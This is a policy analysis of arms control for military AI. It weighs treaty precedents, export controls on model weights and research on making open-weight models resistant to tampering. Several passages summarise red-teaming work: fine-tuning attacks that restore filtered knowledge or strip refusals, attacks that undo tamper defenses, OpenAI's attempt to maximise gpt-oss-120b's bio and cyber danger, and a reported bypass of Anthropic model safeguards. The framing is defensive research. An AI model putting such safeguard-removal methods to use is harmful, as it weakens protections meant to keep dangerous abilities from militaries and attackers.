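Anti-satellite weapons are the most convincing case. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed to ban them three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so the Soviet Union kept asking to list the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States refused but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would risk exposing other military and civilian uses of space. Politics alone does not explain these failures, because the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first round of talks was stalling.

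The authors find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one and neutral evidence in the other five. The lack of any contradicting episode may partly reflect the coding, since the people who proposed the theory also did the rating. For example, they rate military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart for the whole period from 1903 to 2020, but many delegates in Geneva thought airliners and bombers were hard to tell apart. If the 1930s counted as a separate episode with low distinguishability, the failed conference would fit the theory well, but the rating would then depend on whose judgment the authors used.

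Motor vehicles are weak evidence too. No state seems to have proposed a treaty on pickup trucks, although soldiers have mounted machine guns on civilian cars since the First World War. The authors leave out semiconductors and electricity because these are components or enablers of weapons rather than weapons. They add that including them would probably overstate the effect they are testing, since states had little to gain from limiting them. Including trucks could overstate it for the same reason. Without trucks, the dead zone has only four episodes.

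The paper predicts that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable" challenges, which goes beyond its data. It describes AI as an enabling technology, so the rule that excluded electricity from the data would have excluded much of AI too. The mechanism behind the prediction is better supported. Archives show that officials rejected inspections because of what else the inspectors would see, and officials have at least as much reason to worry about inspections of a data center as they did about inspections of a space shuttle.

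### Hickey on the INF Treaty

Hickey looks to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which worked for three decades, as a possible model. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so inspectors did not have to establish what kind of warhead each missile carried. They counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the two countries destroy 2,692 of them. Inspections ended after a set period to limit spying, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a prohibited cruise missile.

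Hickey draws two conditions from this: both governments regarded these missiles as destabilizing, and both were confident that they could identify them. The United States and China have no similar consensus about which AI models are dangerous, and a model has no serial number that an inspector can trust. Besides limits on weapons platforms, Hickey suggests that a state with an advantage in something hard to observe, such as software, could give up part of it in return for concessions on weapons that both sides can count. However, the other side would have to take the software concession largely on trust.

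### Five devices and their AI equivalents

Five devices recur in these agreements.

| Device | Where states used or proposed it | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban preparation for conversion | Article XIV of the Washington treaty | No military data, tools or connections in civilian systems |
| Require a visible difference | SALT II | A mark or a missing ability that sets civilian models apart |
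| Limit the carrier | INF Treaty | Limits on drones, missiles and launchers, whatever software they run |
| Control the whole class | German aircraft after 1922, the Geneva plans, missile exports | Rules for every model above a certain size or ability |
| Accept the risk | Most merchant ships and all pickup trucks | No rule on models, only time to notice and respond |

A deck stiffened to carry guns had little civilian purpose, people in a shipyard could see it, and the 6-inch cap on the guns limited the danger. Some preparations for military AI are similar. An ordinary business has little use for labeled radar images of missile launchers, or for software that turns a model's output into a request for an air strike. An agreement could ban these in civilian products without hurting many customers. It could also include an exception like the one for stiffened decks, letting armies install civilian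 models on secret networks for office work but not connect them to weapons.

An army benefits most from a model that can plan in steps, call tools and learn from a few new examples, and civilian customers buy models for the same abilities. Banning these abilities as military preparations would remove the reason to buy the model. There is also no measure equivalent to a gun's calibre, because nobody can predict how capable a model will become once an army connects it to its own data.

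**Visible differences.** A developer can attach a digital signature to a model file. Like a hash, it reveals any later change to the file. Hickey mentions models that could "identify themselves" in this way, but warns that users could manipulate such an identity. A signature resembles the fairing on the B-52G, which marked an aircraft without changing what it could do. The fairing helped because a bomber is large, is often outdoors and cannot be in two places at once. An army could show inspectors a signed model while running an altered copy in another building.

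SALT II had a stricter rule for the tankers, which needed visible features showing that they could not drop bombs. The equivalent for a model would be to lack an ability that military work requires. A developer could leave weapons data out of the training set, but an army could train the model on that data later. Inspectors also could not tell from the model's file that the ability was missing, so they would have to test the model, and a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

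A visible difference between civilian and military systems is more plausible in the equipment around a model than in the model itself. Missiles and space rockets became easy to tell apart without a treaty requiring it, because their users needed different things. Drone software and office assistants already differ for the same reason. Civilian and military versions of planning and intelligence software may never diverge, because generals and executives want much the same from them.

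Limiting carriers, such as drones and launchers, is the most practical approach for weapons because an inspector can count them without reading their software. However, better software can make each weapon more effective without any visible change. If a treaty allows a state 10,000 attack drones and 15 percent hit their targets, the fleet can make 1,500 hits. If new guidance raises the rate to 75 percent, which is within the range that Ukrainian practitioners gave CSIS, the same fleet can make 7,500. Keeping the total at 1,500 would then require a limit of 2,000 drones. Hickey recognizes this problem and proposes updating agreements as models improve, but negotiators would need to do so about as often as engineers release new software. Limits on carriers would also not cover a planning system like Maven, which directs weapons that its owner already has.

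Nuclear technology is the best precedent for controlling every item that could be converted to military use. An American official observed in 1967 that intelligence could often reveal where nuclear facilities were, but not usually what went on inside them. The same is true of data centers. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants because the inspections revealed little about anything else. West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but only in the nuclear industry. Inspections of all large AI models, by contrast, would extend to banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

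Civilian airliners outgrew the performance limits on German aircraft within a few years. Civilian AI models may outgrow a performance threshold even sooner, because they are improving much faster than airliners did. In an early example, GPT-5 outscored the SALUTE team's specialized model on doctrine.

Governments have tolerated many convertible technologies because conversion took time or the result was weak. Pickup trucks fitted with machine guns are common but not worth a treaty, and cheap drone guidance may end up in the same category. How much risk is acceptable is a political judgment. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from seismologists, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed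 inspectors.

### Where the comparison with ships and rockets fails

These agreements all dealt with objects that took money and materials to duplicate. A navy got one warship from each liner it converted, but an army can copy a converted AI model to every computer able to run it, at almost no cost per copy. Rules for destroying weapons fail for the same reason. An INF inspector who saw a missile destroyed knew that there was one fewer, but an inspector who sees a file deleted can't tell whether backups remain. The Washington treaty's list of parts to remove would work better on a system like Maven. Its owner could disconnect the sensors and delete the strike tools, although restoring them would take far less time than rearming a battleship.

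Models can also be converted much faster than ships. The 1936 treaty gave other navies at least four months to react to an altered ship. The SALUTE team trained its doctrine assistant in about 73 hours, so it could have repeated the process almost 40 times in four months. A notice period would therefore not help with models, though it could still help with large platforms that take years to build.

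Daley compares missile silos, which are large and fixed, with the fermenters that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large computing clusters are visible from outside, like silos, but serve many purposes, like fermenters. Daley proposes that states declare training runs above a certain size and that these runs be monitored while under way, since a violation discovered after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". This may be feasible for the largest runs, but a small fine-tuning run would probably be over before an inspector arrived.

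Finally, an army can convert a civilian AI model without any visible change. It can give a planning model new instructions and connect it to artillery while keeping the same building, chips and even weights. By contrast, even a Q-ship had to uncover its guns to fire them, and a pickup truck needs a weapon in the back.

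## Controls on the base model

An army that converts a general-purpose model may leave nothing for an inspector to find. Many proposals therefore apply to the base model, before anyone has had a chance to convert it. The argument for these upstream controls has four steps:

1. Converting a model is cheap and hard to see.
2. Training a capable base model is expensive and easy to see.
3. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
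4. The base model is therefore the last point at which anyone can check a rule.

The argument that the base model is the last thing inspectors can check works best for conversions that happen entirely in software, such as SALUTE's training run or a new scaffold. Drones and large platforms like Maven leave other evidence that inspectors can look for long after a model has left its developer.

Hardly anyone disputes that publication is irreversible. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Public models do become outdated. A staff planning a campaign would not want a model three years behind the best, but such a model can be adequate for a doctrine assistant.

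The claim about training costs is the weakest of the four, because it is true of only some models and becomes less true each year.

### Limits on training

Training limits set a number of computing operations above which a developer must report a training run, get permission for it, or not do it. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, only required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

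A run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. At the speed and rental price used above to estimate SALUTE's costs, it would take about 71 million GPU-hours, or 33,000 B200s running for three months, and cost about $680 million. A large developer would probably use its chips more efficiently and might need only half as many, but even those would fill a large building, give off a lot of heat, and require many suppliers.

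Qwen3-8B, the base model for SALUTE, took about a sixtieth as much computation to train. It would have been too small to report under the American order, but MIRI's limit would have prohibited it. Alibaba could have met that limit by training the model on 20 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, probably with only slightly worse results. Drone vision models such as YOLOv5 are far below all of these thresholds.

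Training also becomes more efficient, so a fixed threshold covers less and less. If developers need *g* times less computation each year to reach the same ability, the time until a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁴ is:

ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years

This is 4.2 years with *g* = 3 and 2.6 years with *g* = 6. By then, the cost at today's chip prices would have fallen from $680 million to about $7 million, which many armed forces and some private groups could afford. A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but it would then have to cover more and more universities and small companies.

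A limit on training can therefore delay the spread of an ability and give governments a few years to prepare, but it cannot permanently keep militaries from acquiring that ability unless the limit keeps falling.

### Keeping the weights in

Governments can also leave training unrestricted but control where the weights go. This starts with protecting the weights from theft. A developer can encrypt the stored weights, give few employees access to them, and limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them.

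The last measure works because large models are large files. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A closed model of that size would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about 12 hours, but if the servers could send out only one megabyte per second, the theft would take 65 days. At the slower speed, a thief could still copy an 8-billion-parameter model in less than five hours. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee with physical access, who could copy all 5.6 terabytes onto a single hard drive.

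Developers can also release a model in stages, for example by starting with a few trusted customers, then selling access to everyone, and publishing the weights only if nothing has gone wrong. CFG's proposal to tie openness to a risk assessment would make this a general practice. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommended collecting evidence first in an earlier review of open weights. It treated the abilities of closed models as a guide to what open ones would soon be able to do, which would make the interval between the two a warning period.

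Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. That is a narrow skill, and the ranking does not show that Kimi K3 would be as good at planning an air campaign. But it gives reason to ask, as the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* does, whether restricting one company's model controls the ability itself or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere.

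### The export rule of January 2025

The United States came closest to a general upstream rule in the last days of the Biden administration, partly for military reasons. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, as well as cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction.

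The rule put the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations on the export-control list. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, explains how it would have worked:

- Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a license. The government would normally grant one for 17 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, and refuse one for everywhere else.
- The rule reached weights made in other countries if the developer had trained them on controlled American chips.
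- The count of operations included later training as well as pre-training, and nobody could free a controlled model from the rule by fine-tuning it.
- Published weights were exempt, because American export law generally does not cover published technology.

The exemption for published weights also covered models built from them, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. That limit would allow more than 100,000 training runs the size of SALUTE's, or 50 the size of the one Thomson Reuters used for its specialist model.

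The threshold also rose automatically, because a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American rule by publishing a large enough model. This was sensible, since restricting a model achieves little when a rival gives away a similar one, but it meant that the rule could protect only a lead that American companies already had.

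The rule would have prevented none of the best-documented conversions. ChatBIT, EdgeRunner 20B, Salute-LLM and many drone guidance systems all started from published weights. The missile cell in Yemen used Claude on Anthropic's servers and never had the weights, and Maven belongs to the United States.

No company ever had to comply with the rule, because the government announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the requirements burdensome and said they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The bureau promised a replacement but gave no date or content, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. American policy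 thus went back to controlling hardware. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the bureau published guidance the same day on preventing the diversion of advanced chips, and a policy statement on chips used to train AI models.

### Eighteen days of licensing for Claude

The government returned to controlling models on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The 2025 rule had covered copies of weights, but this order covered use of a hosted model, including by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that an American company had reportedly warned officials of a way around the safeguards that gave access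 to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both Anthropic models, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

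One of the order's two legal grounds relates closely to conversion. American regulations let the government require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this ground some factual basis, but it had found no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised companies three times since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

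The episode showed how quickly a government can stop access to a hosted model. A similar order might have cut off the cell in Yemen, but it would also have cut off every hospital and software company using the same models. It could not have cut off access to Kimi K3, which anyone could download a month later.

American controls on publication would also face a constitutional problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

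### Meta's license

Developers who publish a model's weights can attach license terms to them. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. A user who breaks such terms loses the right to use the model, and the developer can sue to enforce them.

Chinese researchers built ChatBIT from Llama 2, a use that Meta told Reuters was unauthorized. Meta had no practical way to sue institutes of the People's Liberation Army in a Chinese court, and ending the researchers' license would not have removed the model from their computers. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported the case, Meta announced that it would let American defense and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir use Llama.

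Before Meta made the exception, its ban on military use of Llama mainly restrained users who respected the license. An American defense contractor has lawyers, and assets Meta could sue for, so it would have avoided Llama while a Chinese military institute used it. After the exception, the license distinguished users more by nationality than by how they used the model.

License bans on military use also depend on every developer choosing to include one. Alibaba published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that does not prohibit military use, so a South Korean defense company could build on it without asking permission. A treaty could require all developers to include a ban. That might keep large companies in law-abiding countries from helping with conversions, but it would do little to stop an army that converts models in secret.

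### Chinese models in American companies

By late 2026 the main supply of capable open weights came from China, and American politicians had begun to treat this as a security problem in itself. In a joint report on 20 November, the chairs of two House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, among the users. They used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

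The chairs worry mostly about dependence. They compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. They say little about a foreign army converting a model, but two of their findings matter for controls on the base model. If Congress has trouble finding out which models American companies run, a foreign inspector would have much more trouble finding out what an army runs. The chairs also conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, keeping American weights secret would not be enough, because the extraction is done by querying hosted models.

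The report's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, because it finds that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. Even politicians who are alarmed by China's open-weight models want American companies to release more of their own.

China may restrict its own releases first. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Days later, in a speech at a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this as a sign that the government had not yet decided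 how to balance openness with control.

In October Beijing published draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats them as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open models, with consequences for every country that has built its AI plans on them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that the most powerful Chinese models will not stay free to download. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times columnist is more cautious and thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the release of open models but has not yet done so.

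If China does restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, armies without a strong AI industry at home would eventually fall behind. The People's Liberation Army would keep its access, because the controls would apply only to foreigners. Copies of Qwen3 and Kimi K3 would remain on thousands of computers around the world, so the controls would limit the capabilities of the next generation of converted models but would not affect the current one.

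### What refusing release would cost

The civilian case against controlling base models is strong. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* uses an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were built, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, 17 trained a model from scratch and 4 did both. More than half therefore depended on weights that someone else had published. Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend on closed ones.

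Just Security argues that closing American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send the world's developers to Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar argument about domestic rules that penalize open models. Nvidia's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and is also used by the US military. Nvidia has a commercial interest here because it sells chips used to run such models, but the comparison is fair. Armies benefited greatly from open-source software, and few people think that preventing this would have been worth losing the software's benefits to everyone else.

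These arguments are most persuasive for small and medium-sized models. Schools, hospitals and national language projects need those models, and withholding them would add little security because so many are already public. The arguments are weaker for a new model that is well ahead of everything available, because a year's delay harms civilian users less and denies an army more. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar middle position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should have the same duty as other developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

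### Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker on military targeting

A different objection is that upstream controls address the wrong danger. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that fear of AI-designed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has shaped the whole debate, and that compute thresholds and limits on publishing weights stem from it. Armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, and neither measure affected this use.

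Critics make three arguments against compute thresholds and withholding model weights. The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, because developers can match a large model with much less. Hiding weights is futile, because attackers can recover training data and parameters by querying a hosted model. And armies can use models built for a particular task, which fall below any threshold.

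The last point has held up best, as the drones in Ukraine show. It is less true of language models, since GPT-5 beat SALUTE's specialized model on doctrine. The point about secrecy is overstated. One study cited to support it, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted only part of a model, which is not enough for a working copy. Distilling a hosted model transfers abilities, but the result is usually weaker than the original.

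They propose controls on data instead. Companies train commercial models on huge amounts of personal information, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the models therefore link commercial data about civilians to military target lists. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and they want restrictions on the sale of such data to cover models trained on it. They also suggest that military AI may need to be entirely separate from commercial foundation models, partly because nobody can trace all the data and labor behind a commercial model or rule out hidden tampering.

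Removing personal data from a base model's training data would help people whom an army might otherwise identify through the model. It would probably limit targeting less than the paper suggests, because targeting needs current information, such as where a phone is tonight, which the weights do not contain. In one of the paper's examples, somebody connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service and had a language model work out a stranger's name and job from the web pages it returned. The personal data came from the service and the web, so a model trained without any could have done the same. The paper's Israeli examples, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, are not foundation models, as the paper acknowledges. Limits on data brokers and on military access to personal records would restrict such systems more directly than any rule on a base model. None of these measures would affect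 software that recognises tanks.

Separating military from commercial models would be more useful to arms control, although Khlaaf and colleagues propose it mainly for security. If armies were allowed to use only models they had trained from scratch, there would be no conversion to detect, and a commercial model found on a military network would be a violation. An army could train its own equivalent of Qwen3-8B for roughly $12 million, but a frontier model would cost hundreds of millions and require experts few armies employ.

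Governments have moved away from separating civilian and military models, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude in Maven with other commercial models. A treaty would need the agreement of the states with the best commercial models, and those states would give up the most by accepting separation.

### Which military systems an upstream rule would affect

| Military system | Typical base model | Effect of a new upstream rule |
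|---|---|---|
| Doctrine assistant | Small open-weight language model | Almost none, because good enough weights are public |
| Drone guidance | Small vision model | None, because the model is public and cheap to train again |
| Planning and targeting support | Strong general model connected to military data | Could keep the newest models from states that cannot train their own, until somebody publishes an equal |
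| Weapons engineering with a coding agent | Strongest available hosted model | Could cut off access to the best models, but not recover software already written |

The more an army narrows a model to one task, the smaller and older its base model can be. Rules on new base models would therefore affect systems that depend on general ability more than those that depend on specialization. This is the opposite of what a treaty on military-specialized models would be meant to do.

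Controls on the base model would also affect some states much more than others. Export controls, secure storage and staged release keep a model from outsiders but not from the developer's own government. Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the debate, argues that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the People's Liberation Army, whether or not anyone publishes its weights. China could make the same argument about a model trained for the Pentagon.

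In an agreement between the United States and China, only limits on training would restrict both sides. The limits would have to cover every very large training run, because a general model has no military purpose that inspectors could identify during training. Both countries would therefore be agreeing to slow civilian AI to limit its military use, and each would need other reasons to want the slowdown.

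## Making released models harder to convert

Limits on training and release determine who gets a base model. A developer could also alter the model so that a hospital or a wholesaler can use it as before, but an army has to spend much more to specialize it for prohibited work. If that succeeded, companies could keep publishing weights without giving every army a model it could cheaply convert. Researchers call this tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a released model withstands before it gains or regains an unwanted ability. Their experiments mostly concern biology and the refusal of harmful requests, so applying the results to military models takes some care.

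### A ratio with a ceiling

Suppose that converting an unprotected model costs *U*, converting the protected version costs *P*, and training a comparable model from scratch costs *T*. The strength of the protection is then:

min(*P*, *T*) ÷ *U*

*T* limits how much protection can raise the cost of conversion, because nobody would pay more to convert a protected model than to train a new one. For SALUTE's doctrine assistant, *U* was about $1,580 and *T* about $12 million, so protection could have made conversion at most about 7,500 times as expensive. Training a new vision model for a drone costs about $150, so protection can add very little to the cost of converting one.

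Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe the aim similarly in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*: a defense should increase the number of training steps a harmful use requires, without making the model worse at what it already does. They exclude attackers who have the resources to train from scratch or to distill the model. Excluding distillation matters here because military teams already use it.

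The ratio isn't useful when the unprotected model already has the unwanted ability, because *U* is then practically zero. This is true of most of the biology experiments, so *P* ÷ *T* is more informative for them. It gives the cost of undoing the protection as a share of the original training cost.

### Leaving material out of pre-training

The most direct method is to keep the unwanted material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this to keep models from learning biology related to weapons. They trained the models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A language model listed telltale terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects, and software flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the stricter version, the team removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pre-training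 documents. In the milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents, and the team kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

The filtered models did no better than guessing on one form of the biology test, and their general knowledge did not suffer. When the team then retrained them on the kind of material it had filtered out, they withstood up to 10,000 training steps (each step adjusts the weights once) and about 305 million tokens of it. Defenses that developers add after pre-training had usually failed within several hundred steps.

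However, 305 million tokens is only 0.06 percent of 550 billion. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a retraining run costs about $50 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make.

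A later test by Rosati and colleagues was less favorable. They retrained the strictly filtered model until it scored 60 percent on the biology test, which took about 126 steps in the fastest case. That is about 13 times the 10 steps that an ordinary Llama model of similar size needed, although the two models differ in more than the filtering. The 60 percent score may also overstate what the model learned. The model scored 41 percent before retraining, and O'Brien's team had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard version of the test. For its own experiments, that team removed questions that models could guess.

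Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training text by individual words instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical words, and the training software either ignored them when adjusting the weights or replaced them with a blank. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

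The paper reports a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. This figure doesn't measure how much retraining it would take to restore the knowledge. The best-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining as a model whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge after training. That is still not very much retraining, because erasure is easy to reverse.

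In the newest measurement, from October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with and without viral proteins. These models learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, and the ones tested had from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse on such proteins but left their other abilities nearly intact, and the effect grew with model size. But retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79. By the standard formula, the retraining took 0.25 to 0.42 percent of the computation used in pre-training.

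Larger models did take more computation to restore. The largest needed at least three times as much as one with 650 million weights, and the team thinks the amount required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That is a guess based on a few small models, and Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend when they measured retraining as a share of pre-training. For now, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough and that governments or developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

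How much material the developer removes also matters. When OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, it filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with a similarly capable OpenAI model trained on the full datasets and found no clear difference in biology. Teaching models false information did not help either. When O'Brien's team added biology papers rewritten to be incorrect to the training data, the filtered models often did better on the test, perhaps because they had picked up the vocabulary.

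### Training that anticipates tampering

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model. Other methods take a finished model and train it further to resist an attacker's fine-tuning. The developer collects examples of the unwanted behavior, simulates fine-tuning on them, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. The developer also mixes in ordinary examples to try to preserve the model's other skills. Tamirisa and colleagues published the best-known version, TAR, in 2024.

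TAR has not held up well. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a TAR-protected model reached the target score in as few as 66 steps, about seven times the 10 steps the ordinary Llama model took.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination. It scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Tampering could raise every model's compliance score above 0.74, including those of the defended models. The paper also cites a review which found that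 developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last several hundred.

Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so these results provide little evidence about how hard it is to teach a model something new. They do show that a treaty should not rely on a developer's own test of its defense.

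Rosati and colleagues propose a defense that needs no extra training. It rearranges some of the weights so that the model still gives the same answers but further training becomes unstable. The change takes under 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights, and it moved scores on general tests by at most a point. At full strength, the defense made ordinary fine-tuning fail at every setting the team tried.

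The same paper also proves that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it, along with a broad class of similar defenses, and that the developer has to strengthen the protection enormously to make undoing it slightly harder. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing accidental misuse, where such a defense is useful, and stopping a motivated attacker, which is what a military institute would be.

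The method also hinders civilian users, because it interferes with training on any data. A retailer that wanted to fine-tune the model on its conversations with customers would face the same obstacle as an army that wanted to fine-tune it on its manuals.

### Models that break when retrained

A third approach tries to prepare a model so that training it for a prohibited purpose damages the whole model. Henderson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) trains the model for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful questions and answers, refusals to the same questions, and 4,000 ordinary examples.

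During training, software calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights so that the model does better on the examples at hand. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for the harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient for the ordinary ones. The method adds this term to the quantity that training tries to make small:

cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ₒ)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. Training pushes it toward −1, so that each step toward the harmful skill is also a step away from ordinary competence. Another part of the training makes the harmful skill slower to learn, so an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

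The team tested five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The protected models stayed mostly harmless after light retraining on harmful data and became useless for any task after heavy retraining. People could still fine-tune the protected models for ordinary tasks. *CTRAP* (2025) reports similar results for another method of this kind on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each defense's developers ran the tests themselves, so the gap that Hossain and colleagues describe is a reason to wait for outside results.

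### OpenAI's attempt to convert its own model

In 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good data and at least a million dollars for chips, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using reinforcement learning, they cut the model's refusals to almost zero without hurting its other abilities. They also trained it to use a web browser on expert biology material and gave it hacking exercises to improve its cybersecurity skills.

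Overall, the retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" level of risk. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

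OpenAI was judging its own product, and the comparison is now dated, since the best open-weight models of late 2026 are much stronger than o3. The test also covered only whether someone could turn the model into a biological or cyber threat. It did not cover conversions like EdgeRunner's infantry assistant, a military version of the smaller gpt-oss model published about two months after the release.

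The procedure could still be useful for a treaty. A developer or an inspector could estimate how hard a model is to convert by attempting the conversion before release and recording what it took. The main weakness of such tests, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, is that a better attacker may always do more than the testers did.

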